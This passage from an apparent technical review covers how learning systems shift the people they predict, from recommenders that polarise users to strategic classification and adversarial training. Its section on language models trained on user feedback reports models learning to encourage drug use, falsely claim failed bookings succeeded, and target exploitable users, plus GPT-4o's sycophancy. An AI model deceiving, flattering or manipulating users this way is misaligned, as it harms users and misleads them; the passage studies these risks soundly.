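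Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and the large populations often failed. A larger population is more likely to contain a learner that cooperates by chance, and a shorter interval gives PBT more opportunities to copy it.

Even without PBT, counting only the current reward was not a complete safeguard. Q-learning, a standard method that here averages the rewards each action has earned, mostly cooperated by the end of 10 of 30 runs. The agent usually repeats its last move, so most of its records of cooperating come from rounds that followed cooperation, when rewards are higher. The averages therefore make cooperation look better than it is. This result depended on a contrived start, in which the agent was given a made-up memory of a bad defection and a favourable first round. Without that start, the agents always learned to defect.

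### Context swapping

The proposed remedy, context swapping, runs one copy of the environment for each learner and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. When a learner cooperates, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit, so PBT is much less likely to favour the one that cooperated. Context swapping cut failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, in which agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

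Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with 10 types of reader and 10 types of article. When an article appears at the top of the page, the type of reader who sees it becomes more interested in similar articles. Readers who like what they see at the top also return more often. They trained a small neural network to predict clicks and compared 20 learners with and without PBT, using an interval of 10 steps and 20 trials.

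PBT made the predictions accurate sooner. It also changed readers' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader. A more accurate recommender might shift readers more anyway, so the researchers also compared learners at equal accuracy. PBT produced more shift than ordinary training above 60% accuracy, and less at low accuracy. They infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

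Context swapping did not work here. It had no significant effect on the shift with PBT, and mainly hampered learning without PBT. The copies start with the same readers but diverge, so the best predictions for one copy may be wrong for the next. A real platform that rotated its recommenders among groups of users would probably have the same problem.

The simulation guaranteed that readers would shift, so the experiment shows only that PBT can increase the shift. The pattern also depended on the audience changing faster than individual interests.

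### Recommenders that plan ahead

A recommender that maximises engagement over many steps has by design the incentive that PBT revealed by accident. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, say that such a system exploits user tampering if it makes some recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations did not affect preferences. By this definition, a coin forecaster who has seen 83.3% of tosses land 1 and announces 1 is tampering, because the same record would call for 0.833 if forecasts did not affect the coin. A forecaster who only retrains is not tampering, because they would announce 0.833 in either case.

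Their simulated recommender offers each user 30 articles, one at a time, from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. Users who see articles from the opposing side become more likely to click on articles from their own, an effect loosely based on research into polarisation. With left-leaning users, the trained recommender began by testing centrist and left-wing articles. In the second quarter of the sequence it showed mostly right-wing articles, which few of these users clicked on. In the second half it showed left-wing articles to users who had become more partisan. It did the reverse with right-leaning users, but did not use this strategy on centrists, since it could not polarise them.

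A crude alternative, which chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with the most successful one, earned similar rewards. Banning tampering would therefore have reduced engagement only slightly in this simulation. But training produced tampering every time, so a designer cannot assume that a system will learn a harmless policy just because one would do nearly as well.

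Kasirzadeh and Evans considered whether remedies for reward tampering, in which a system corrupts its own reward function, would also work here. Most would not, because users' opinions are part of the environment that produces the clicks, not part of the reward function. One remedy that might work is to reward the system for the engagement that a model of the user's preferences predicts, instead of for actual clicks. But if a user became interested in politics independently of the system, the model would be out of date and the system would keep showing them little political content.

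### Scoring a system as if it had no influence

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise this idea. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, as political beliefs may be. The designer picks a default action, works out how the delicate part would develop under it, and scores every other action as if the delicate part had developed that way. The system then gets no credit for results it achieves by changing people's beliefs.

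If the default is to publish nothing, the forecaster treats the coin as fair and announces 0.5. The real coin still responds to the announcement and lands on 1 in 70% of tosses, so the risk is 0.25. The forecaster gives up the whole gain from steering but still shifts the coin.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare such a part to a puzzle box that opens under pressure in the right places but survives fumbling. The method also requires knowing what would have happened under the default, which experiments can't reveal beyond a single step, so the designer again needs a response model.

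### Learned preferences and safe shifts

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) accept that every recommender influences its users and try to limit that influence directly. They learn how users' preferences change, then penalise changes the designer has no reason to trust.

Preferences are hidden, so the designer has to infer them from choices. In the model, a user's preferences are a vector u, an item is a vector x, and the item's value to the user is the dot product u · x. The user sees a list of items and is exponentially more likely to pick those with higher values. The designer has to assume this choice rule but doesn't need to know how preferences change. A neural network estimates the user's next preferences from their past lists and choices. Training adjusts the network so that those preferences, combined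 with the choice rule, predict what the user picked next. To preview a new recommender, the designer has it produce a list, simulates the user's choice, adds both to the history, and repeats.

Safe shifts are the changes that the designer trusts, and they define a trust region. Carroll and colleagues use two. In the first, the user's preferences stay as they were initially. In the second, they change as they would under a recommender that picks items at random, which stands in for natural development. Carroll and colleagues then compare the value of each item the user chose, as judged by the user's actual preferences, with its value as judged by the safe ones. A large gap means that the user now likes things they would not otherwise have come to like. The penalised recommender maximises the equally weighted sum of the values under current, initial and natural preferences.

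A simplified version for the coin gives equal weight to the loss on the actual tosses and the loss on a fair coin. The table compares it with the other approaches for β = 0.4.

| What the forecaster minimises | Forecast | Chance of a 1 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the tosses the forecast produces | 1 | 0.9 | 0.100 |
| Loss on the latest batch, with retraining | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.139 |
| Loss on the actual tosses plus loss on a fair coin | 0.667 | 0.767 | 0.189 |
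| Loss on a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.250 |

The penalised forecast of 0.667 matches the minimax designer's forecast when β could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. The minimax designer was cautious because the response was uncertain, whereas the penalised forecaster knows the response exactly but is cautious about using it. The method of Carroll and colleagues therefore has to learn the response, as plug-in optimisation does, but the set that the designer chooses limits what the system may do to people rather than what people may do to the system.

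#### The simulated results

The researchers trained the network on 10,000 simulated user histories of ten steps each. In some regions of preference space, users chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. The next table gives total values for recommenders trained on the true user dynamics. A short-sighted recommender maximises only the value of the next choice.

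| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing things that had no value by their initial standards. The penalty cut its engagement by 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. The penalised recommenders' higher sum is unsurprising, since they were built to maximise it.

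The method still worked when the recommender trained only on the learned model of users, which is more impressive. Measured on the true users, the sum was then 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The learned model overestimated the sum for the harmful policy, the unpenalised long-horizon recommender in the table, at 8.91 instead of 6.33, but still ranked it below the penalised one.

#### Penalising harmless change

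Carroll and colleagues admit that no list of safe shifts is likely to be complete, so the penalty will also fall on some harmless policies. If a recommender introduces someone to opera and they come to love it, the change counts against the recommender unless random recommendations would have had the same effect. The penalised long-horizon recommender had a related problem. Its users' choices suited their initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28), so it was partly serving their old preferences.

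*Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes a budget that limits how far a system may shift a person's preferences, both in total and in a single step. A budget allows some harmless change, but it can conflict with accuracy. If the forecaster may move the coin's chance of landing 1 by at most 0.1 from one half, an accurate forecast would exceed the budget. The highest permitted forecast is 0.25, even though the coin would then land 1 in 60% of tosses.

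*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) uses a learned model of users for the opposite purpose, as a practice environment for recommenders meant to increase engagement. The technique itself does not lead a company to add the penalty.

### Short-sighted systems also shift people

Hiding or removing a system's incentive to influence users does not remove the influence. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the short-sighted recommender pushed users towards the same region as the long-horizon one, though less strongly. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a platform that influences users without planning, by repeatedly recommending the same position on an issue. A user who always clicks ends up with a weighted average of their original view and the recommended one. With equal weights, someone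 who began fully opposed (−1) and saw only favourable articles (+1) would end up neutral. Users who gradually reduce their use drift back to their original view, so in this model the protection comes from users' behaviour rather than the platform's incentives.

Krueger and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them, and they often prefer the first, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments. Their position is reasonable if accidental influence is mostly harmless and deliberate influence is not. Establishing that requires measurements on real users, because the designers of a simulation decide how its users respond.

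### Language models trained on user feedback

Krueger and colleagues (2020) and Carroll and colleagues (2022) ran early simulations with small models and invented users. The same concern has since arisen about chatbots, whose makers can train them on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, on ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged drug use when users said they wanted to hear that, and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. In one setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful and gave better ratings later if they went ahead. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which changed what users did. When only 2% of users would reward such behaviour, the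 model learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else.

These conversations lasted one or two turns. Training over horizons of up to ten turns was unstable and did not make the harm significantly worse, which the researchers attribute to weak training methods. A short horizon therefore did not prevent the harm, and common safeguards did little to reduce it. Mixing in safety data, even as 75% of the training set, barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved scores on standard safety tests. Filtering out bad conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The study had no real users, and the researchers acknowledge that the ratings in some settings were unrealistic.

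In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it after a trial with a small number of users went well.

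This case is weaker evidence of self-induced shift than it may seem. A model that flatters people who already enjoy flattery exploits their tastes without changing them. The case does show that a company can train on user approval, see approval rise, and take that as a sign of quality.

#### Does preference training cause the flattery?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human preferences makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs. In this kind of training, a reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high rewards. In the simplest case, all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers earn another. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by

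exp(b × gap)

where b is the strength of the training and the gap is how much more agreement earns than correction. If b × gap is 1, a model that agreed with 30% of false beliefs will agree with 54%. If the gap is negative, training reduces agreement.

To measure the gap, Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of questions that contained a user's mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts. They also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, as ChatGPT's users do, because a rater who shares the mistake will prefer the answer that repeats it.

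In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) dispute that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three open model families on three measures of sycophancy after each stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had only learned to predict text and imitate example answers, they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), some earlier studies found sycophancy in models before preference training, while others found that later training amplifies it.

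The two results are compatible because a model that already agrees 92% of the time has little room to get worse. The same training that raised agreement from 30% to 54% would raise it from 92% to only 97%. This limit cannot explain the four comparisons in which the score fell, where the rewards may have favoured correction. Yang and colleagues also did not study models that developers keep retraining on live users' ratings, so their finding offers little evidence about OpenAI's update.

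This question matters for the remedy. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops preference training from making a model more sycophantic. Like the definition of a safe shift, the penalty is based on change from a trusted baseline. If the baseline model already flatters people, the penalty preserves the flattery. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

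#### Which satisfaction to reward

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement, OpenAI concluded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. Krueger and colleagues would see a risk in this, since a longer horizon can reveal incentives that a short one hides. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports a pattern that a system with a longer horizon might find. In logs from people who had developed delusions while using chatbots, conversations continued for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. This is only a correlation, but a chatbot rewarded for long conversations could learn from it.

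*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that can expose a person, Bob, to conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes this at first, and the system loses 100 points, but he then becomes a believer and awards 100 points each time. Over three steps or more, a system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him. One that always uses his initial preferences will not convert him, but if he starts out as a believer, it will keep him one. A shorter horizon removes the reason to convert Bob, but in other cases it can create new reasons to influence people. The paper compares eight objectives that take changing preferences into account. Each either allowed influence that people would object to or was so cautious that in many settings the best action was to do nothing.

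## What a wrong model costs and what caution costs

To choose between trusting a response model and guarding against many possible responses, a designer has to compare the loss if the model is wrong with the loss from guarding against responses that never come. For the coin, this takes a short calculation. For larger systems, theorists have worked out how much damage a wrong model can do, and researchers in image recognition have measured the loss from caution.

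### Three forecasts for one coin

Suppose again that the forecaster knows only that β lies between 0 and 0.4. The minimax forecast of 0.5 has a risk of 0.25, while announcing 1 has a risk of 0.5 if β is 0 and 0.1 if β is 0.4. If β can take only these two values, and is 0.4 with probability q, the expected loss from announcing 1 is 0.5 − 0.4q. This is below 0.25 only if q is above 0.625, so a forecaster who is 60% sure that β is 0.4 should still prefer 0.5 to 1.

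Another option is to minimise the worst-case regret. The regret of a forecast is its risk minus the lowest risk achievable under the same β. If β is 0, the lowest achievable risk is 0.25, and announcing θ has a regret of (θ − 0.5)². If β is 0.4, the lowest achievable risk is 0.1, and the regret is 0.4 − 0.6θ + 0.2θ². Between 0.5 and 1, raising the forecast increases the regret under β = 0 and reduces it under β = 0.4. Both regrets are 0.0625 at a forecast of 0.75. At that forecast, the regret is smaller for values of β in between (0.004 at β = 0.2), so a forecaster who announces 0.75 has a risk at most 0.0625 higher than somebody who knew β.

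| Forecast | Risk if β = 0 | Risk if β = 0.4 | Worst risk | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (minimax) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 (minimax regret) | 0.3125 | 0.1625 | 0.3125 | 0.0625 |
| 1 (trusting β = 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

"Worst case" can therefore mean several different criteria. Forecasters who announce 0.5 and those who announce 0.75 both guard against the worst β, but they count losses differently. If the coin ignores forecasts, nobody can get the risk below 0.25, and regret leaves out this unavoidable part. A forecaster who would go bankrupt if the average loss reached 0.3 should announce 0.5, because announcing 0.75 gives an average loss of 0.3125 if β is 0. A forecaster whose clients will compare the results with a better-informed rival's has good reason to announce 0.75.

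Widening the uncertainty set so that β could be anything from −0.4 to 0.4 would leave the minimax forecast at 0.5, but it would lower the minimax-regret forecast to 0.627 and raise its worst regret to 0.102.

Neither forecaster has to state a probability, but each acts as if they had one in mind. The coin's risk is linear in β, so the best forecast for somebody who assigns probabilities depends only on their average β. The best forecast is 0.5 for somebody certain that β is 0, and 0.75 for somebody whose average is 0.25. Somebody has that average if they give β = 0.4 a probability of 0.625 and β = 0 the rest. For them, announcing 0.5 and announcing 1 both have an expected loss of 0.25, while announcing 0.75 has an expected loss of 0.219. A designer who considers only full trust and full caution would miss this better forecast between them.

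### How a small error about costs can ruin a classifier

Small errors about the coin do little harm. A forecaster who assumes β is 0.2 when it is 0.25 announces 0.667 instead of 0.75, which raises the risk by only 0.003. In strategic classification, small errors can do far more harm.

Suppose nine in ten of a bank's applicants are unqualified and score 0.99, while the rest are qualified and score 1.01. Applicants will raise their scores by up to 0.5, beyond which the loan isn't worth the effort. A threshold of 1.5 separates the two groups, since the unqualified can reach only 1.49. But if the bank wrongly believes the limit is 0.45, it will set the threshold at 1.45. Everyone can reach that, so the bank lends to all the unqualified applicants and misjudges 90% of the total. If the bank makes the opposite mistake, assuming a limit of 0.5 when it is 0.45, nobody can reach the 1.5 threshold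 and the bank misjudges the 10% who are qualified.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that the same can happen with any error about the cost, however small. They study designers who have to commit to one classifier without trying others first, as a financial regulator or a health service in an epidemic might. The cost of a change in their model depends on its distance, with some features more expensive to change than others. Take any two such costs, c₁ and c₂, that weight the features differently, and any share ε up to one half. The theorem says that there is a population with two properties:

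- For each cost, some linear classifier makes no errors when people respond under that cost.
- Any classifier that makes no errors under c₁ has an error rate of ε under c₂, and any classifier that makes no errors under c₂ has an error rate of 1 − ε under c₁.

(The published theorem misprints the final c₁ as c₂. A classifier cannot be both perfect and mostly wrong under the same cost, and the proof matches the version given here.) In the bank example, c₁ is the cost that lets applicants gain 0.5, c₂ is the cost that lets them gain 0.45, and ε is 10%.

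The proof works like the example. It places unqualified people on one plane and qualified people on a parallel plane, with a gap smaller than the difference between how far people move under the two costs. A threshold that separates the groups after they move under one cost therefore has both groups on the same side under the other.

All of the damage comes from not knowing the cost. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that a designer who knows the cost loses no accuracy, because the designer can raise the threshold to cancel the response.

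Designers can't guarantee safety by assuming that people can move further than they probably can, because some movement helps the designer. Qualified applicants who start below the threshold correct the bank's mistake when they raise their scores enough to pass, and a threshold that is too high prevents them from passing. In the example, this error affected only 10% of applicants because so few were qualified. If nine in ten had been qualified, the cautious guess would have been the one that misjudged 90%.

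### How typical the damage is

The theorem allows the population to depend on the designer's error, so it describes the worst case. If the bank's applicants have scores spread evenly between 0 and 2, as in the earlier threshold example, the same mistake about the limit causes the bank to misjudge only 2.5% of them.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also work out a less contrived case. Half of the people are qualified and half are not, and the features of each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread σ in every direction. Let m be the distance from the centre of either group to the midpoint between them. Let e be the designer's error about how far people will move along the line joining the centres. The error rate then rises by

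Φ(m/σ) − ½ [Φ((m − e)/σ) + Φ((m + e)/σ)]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If m is 2σ, a designer who knows the cost misclassifies 2.3% of people. An error e of half of σ adds 1.4 percentage points, an error of σ adds 5.7, and an error of 2σ adds 22.7. Small errors about movement therefore do little harm here, and the harm can never exceed one half.

But a small error in the assumed cost can still cause a large error in predicted movement. Suppose somebody has 1 to gain, and the designer overestimates the cost of changing a feature by 0.01 per unit. If the true cost is 2, the person will move 0.5 units instead of the predicted 0.498. If the true cost is 0.01, they will move 100 units instead of the predicted 50. Designers therefore most need accurate estimates for features that cost very little to change.

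Having many features makes this worse. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld computed the formula for populations with more and more features, where the added features cost less to change and the designer misjudged every cost by the same proportion. The added error rose rapidly towards one half. In these calculations the groups also became easier to tell apart as features were added, so a designer who tested the classifier on people who were not responding to it would have seen its accuracy improve.

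### Why a milder bound is also true

By contrast, Lin and Zrnic conclude that, under the plug-in bound described earlier, a slightly wrong response model does only slight harm. The two results are compatible because Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld measure the error in the assumed cost, whereas Lin and Zrnic measure it in the data the designer expects to see, or in the risk calculated from those data.

Lin and Zrnic also relate the two measures. In one of their models, people within a certain distance of the classifier's boundary move to it. If the density of people's scores is never above φ, a designer who misjudges that distance by Δ misplaces at most a share φΔ of the population. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 2, the density is 0.5, so an error of 0.05 misplaces at most 2.5% of applicants. The excess error rate is then at most four times that share, or 10%, and in the example it was 2.5%.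 If everyone scores either 0.99 or 1.01, the density has no such limit. The same error of 0.05 can then misplace the whole population, and the bound is too large to be reassuring.

Before deploying a model, a bank can partly check which situation it is in, because its records show how tightly applicants' scores cluster. A rough estimate of the cost is enough if few applicants score close to any likely threshold. If many do, the bank needs a precise estimate, which the one-shot designer cannot get. Lin and Zrnic's designer can get one by trying many models and fitting the distance to the responses.

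A small excess risk does not show that the designer's model is close to the best one. In the earlier example of the curved coin, the plug-in forecast was 0.75 and the best forecast was 1, although their risks differed by only 0.019. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) bounds the distance between the plug-in optimum and the true one, but only if the true or the fitted risk curves upwards strongly enough. It recommends assuming this about the fitted risk, since the designer rarely knows the true response. The distance matters when the choice of model affects people in ways that the loss leaves out, as when a company overstates how well its drug works.

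### Choosing one classifier for many costs

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld choose the classifier with the smallest worst-case loss over a set of plausible costs, because no single guess about the cost is safe. Suppose the bank's applicants have evenly spread scores and can raise them by some amount between 0.25 and 0.5. A threshold of 1.25 is right if the amount is 0.25, and 1.5 is right if it is 0.5, but each misjudges 12.5% of applicants in the other case. A threshold of 1.375 never misjudges more than 6.25%, so the most robust threshold is in the middle of the range rather than at the cautious end.

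With many features, the designer cannot find the answer by inspection. The method scores each person with a version of the hinge loss, a standard loss for training classifiers:

max{0, 1 − y(s + k)}

Here y is 1 for a qualified person and −1 for an unqualified one, s is the person's score before responding, and k is the largest increase in score that anyone would find worthwhile. An unqualified person adds nothing to the loss if s + k is −1 or less, and a qualified person adds nothing if s + k is 1 or more.

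For a given classifier, the costs in the set affect this loss only through k. The algorithm can therefore find the worst cost by searching over a single number, however many features there are. It then adjusts the classifier to do better against that cost, finds the new worst cost, and repeats. A larger k increases the loss on unqualified people but reduces it on qualified ones, which can leave the search stuck at a poor solution. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prevent this by adding a penalty proportional to k, which also discourages the classifier from relying on features that are easy to change. They prove that the gap to the best possible worst-case loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps, so halving the gap takes four times as many steps.

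This method limits the damage from uncertainty but cannot always remove it. When everyone scores 0.99 or 1.01 and the limit could be anything from 0.45 to 0.5, the lowest worst-case error rate is 10%, which the bank could also achieve by rejecting everybody. The guarantee also covers only costs inside the set, though Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld conjecture that it weakens gradually outside. Their paper includes no tests on data, so it does not show how much accuracy the method would lose in practice.

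### What it costs to prepare for every attack

The best measurements of that sacrifice come from image recognition, where an opponent who knows the network alters images to make it fail. *Adversaries with Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. The opponent could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, which people rarely notice. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the algorithm searches for the most harmful permitted change to each training image and the network learns from the altered image. This is minimax design with an uncertainty set that contains every permitted change to every image.

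An ordinary network classified 93.1% of unaltered images correctly and 0% of attacked ones. An adversarially trained network with the same architecture scored 79.8% and 45.5%. Caution lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 13.3 percentage points. If all errors are equally bad, the adversarially trained network is the better choice only when opponents attack more than about 23% of images.

Ehrenberg and colleagues argue that this drawback is needlessly large because adversarial training assumes that the opponent gains from any error. Real opponents usually want something more specific. Somebody who tampers with road signs to disrupt traffic gains more from turning "stop" into "yield" than from confusing two similar signs. The researchers tested the adversarially trained network against much weaker opponents than it had been trained for. Against opponents with only one useful wrong answer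 for each class, such as "cat" for every dog, its accuracy averaged 69.9%, ranging from 59.8% against the hardest to 77.3% against the easiest. With three useful wrong answers per class, the average was 58.5%.

### Narrowing the set by what opponents want

In place of a set of possible changes to images, the designer can specify a set U of possible incentives. Each incentive u lists which wrong answers would benefit the opponent for each true class. Strategic training then chooses the network f that minimises

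max over u in U of E loss(y, f(x + δ))

where x is an image, y is its true class, and δ is the permitted change that is best for an opponent with incentive u. If U contains every possible incentive, this is adversarial training. If it contains only an opponent who wants nothing, it is ordinary training. The designer can therefore choose any degree of caution between the two, and can base the choice on what opponents are likely to want.

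Training against a large set of possible opponents need not take much computation. For example, training against one opponent who gains whenever an animal is mistaken for a vehicle, or the reverse, is enough to defend against every opponent who wants any of those mistakes.

The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images classified correctly. The third column gives each network's accuracy against the opponents it was trained for, and the fourth gives the adversarially trained network's accuracy against the same opponents.

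| Opponent assumed in training | Unaltered images | Assumed opponent | Adversarially trained network, same opponent | Opponent who gains from any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1 | – | – | 0.0 |
| One known wrong answer per class | 90.6 | 76.6 | 68.6 | 30.2 |
| Wrong answers in the other category | 85.1 | 73.4 | 67.4 | 33.4 |
| Wrong answers in the same category | 78.9 | 52.5 | 49.6 | 40.7 |
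| Any wrong answer | 79.8 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 45.5 |

When the designer knew exactly what the opponent wanted, the model regained most of the accuracy on unaltered images that it had lost through caution, and the defence improved by 8 points. Knowing only that the opponent wanted to confuse animals with vehicles still helped a good deal. Knowing that the opponent wanted to confuse one animal with another, or one vehicle with another, helped much less, and accuracy on unaltered images fell slightly. Unrestricted attacks mostly cause this kind of confusion anyway, so ruling out the rest left the problem almost as hard. The gain from narrowing the set of attacks therefore depends on how hard the excluded attacks were to defend against, as well as on how many there were.

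Part of the gain may be an artefact of the test. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, networks trained against one known wrong answer per class classified 76.4% of attacked images correctly but only 53.9% of unaltered ones, although attacks should make images harder to classify. This is probably because the opponent chose each alteration according to the image's true class, so the networks could learn to recognise the class from the alteration. A real opponent who noticed this would choose alterations differently.

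### When the assumed incentives are wrong

The last column of the table shows one drawback of narrowing the set. Every strategically trained network did worse than the adversarially trained one against an opponent who gained from any error. A more dangerous opponent knows which attacks the designer has ignored and uses only those. Ehrenberg and colleagues tested this case with VGG, a different network architecture. A network trained against confusions between animals and vehicles was 69.8% accurate against them, compared with 56.8% for an adversarially trained network. When the opponent instead confused animals with other animals and vehicles with other vehicles, the first network was 23.8% accurate and the adversarially trained one 46.4%.

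The designer therefore gains 13 points under attack if the assumption is right and loses 22.6 if it is wrong. On attacked images alone, the assumption is worth making only if it is at least 63% likely to be right, almost the same threshold as for the coin. Accuracy on unaltered images counts in favour of the narrower set, because the strategically trained network scored 80.3% on them and the other scored 67.7%. An ordinary network got almost every attacked image wrong, so even a badly chosen set was much better than none.

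A designer can hedge by training partly against the expected opponent and partly against random others. More hedging reduced both the gain when the expectation was right and the loss when it was wrong. Against the hardest single-answer opponent, strategic training still beat adversarial training even when 80% of the training was against other opponents. But against the worst unexpected opponent, strategic training did worse than adversarial training at every level of hedging.

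Past attacks can also reveal what an opponent wants. Ehrenberg and colleagues simulated opponents who each found one to three wrong answers per class useful. Given the number of useful answers per class, they recovered every opponent's complete list from the alterations to the images. From only the predictions of an adversarially trained network, they recovered between 77% and 90% of the list, because failed attacks left little trace. Designers have this evidence only after their system has been attacked, and it doesn't show what a new opponent wants.

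### Robust accuracy in 2026

The network that scored 79.8% and 45.5% was small, and larger networks lose less accuracy on unaltered images when trained to resist attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares ordinary models with 186 robust ones from RobustBench, a public catalogue that tests all its models with the same attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model against changes of up to 8/255 correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.3% of attacked ones. The best ordinary model scores 99.5% on unaltered images. If it fails on every attacked image, as the ordinary network of Ehrenberg and colleagues did, the robust model is the better choice once opponents attack more than about 7% of images.

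Most robust models lose more accuracy than this, especially on harder tasks. The table gives the average loss on unaltered images, in percentage points. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Images and largest pixel change | Compared with the best ordinary model | Compared with an ordinary model of the same or similar design |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
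| ImageNet, 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column better measures what is lost through caution, because the robust models often use older designs than the best ordinary ones. It is less exact, though, because Bunzel had to use a similar design for about half of the models. With exact matches only, the figure for CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0, while the other two barely change. All the CIFAR-10 models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures don't reflect any later progress.

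Some of the reduction in lost accuracy comes from using more computing. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised the record accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 71% to 74% by training on 300 million synthetic images. Each step of adversarial training takes about nine times as much computing as an ordinary step. From the trend across many smaller models, the researchers predicted that accuracy would level off near 90% however much computing anyone used. Reaching that level by scale alone would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

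They also found that people classify only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because the attack had changed the rest so much that the original label no longer fitted. The uncertainty set therefore includes images whose supposedly correct label is wrong, and being cautious by training a network to give that label does harm without any benefit. A designer who sets a limit on how far loan applicants can change their features could make the same mistake by including applicants who have really become creditworthy.

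### Caution that changes nothing

Adversarial training at least provides protection. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) shows that some forms of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) do not. The paper studies sets of distributions, such as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) ball, in which how common each case is can change but the case itself cannot.

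Suppose the designer cares only about the error rate, so that every error costs 1 and every correct answer costs 0. The worst distribution in the ball then simply makes the errors more common. With a radius of 0.044, a classifier that is wrong on 10% of the original cases is wrong on 20% in the worst case, and one that is wrong on 20% is wrong on about 33%. The worst-case error rate depends only on the original error rate and rises with it. The classifier with the lowest error rate on the original data therefore also has the lowest worst-case error rate, and the designer ends up with the classifier that ordinary training aims for. (If the radius is so large that every classifier could be wrong all the time, the worst case does not favour any of them.)

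In practice, designers train with smooth losses because the error rate is hard to minimise directly. Hu and colleagues prove that robust training with a smooth loss is equivalent to ordinary training with a steeper loss, which gives large errors more weight. The steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers, such as mislabelled cases, and does not generally make its error rate more robust.

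The argument also applies to Xue and Sun's approach, which puts a KL ball of the same radius around each model's predicted response. If the loss is the error rate, the worst case again depends only on the predicted error rate, so the robust optimum is the same as the ordinary performative optimum. The robust models in their credit experiment differed from the ordinary one because the experiment used a smooth loss instead of the error rate. The argument does not apply to Wasserstein balls or adversarial training, where the cases themselves can change.

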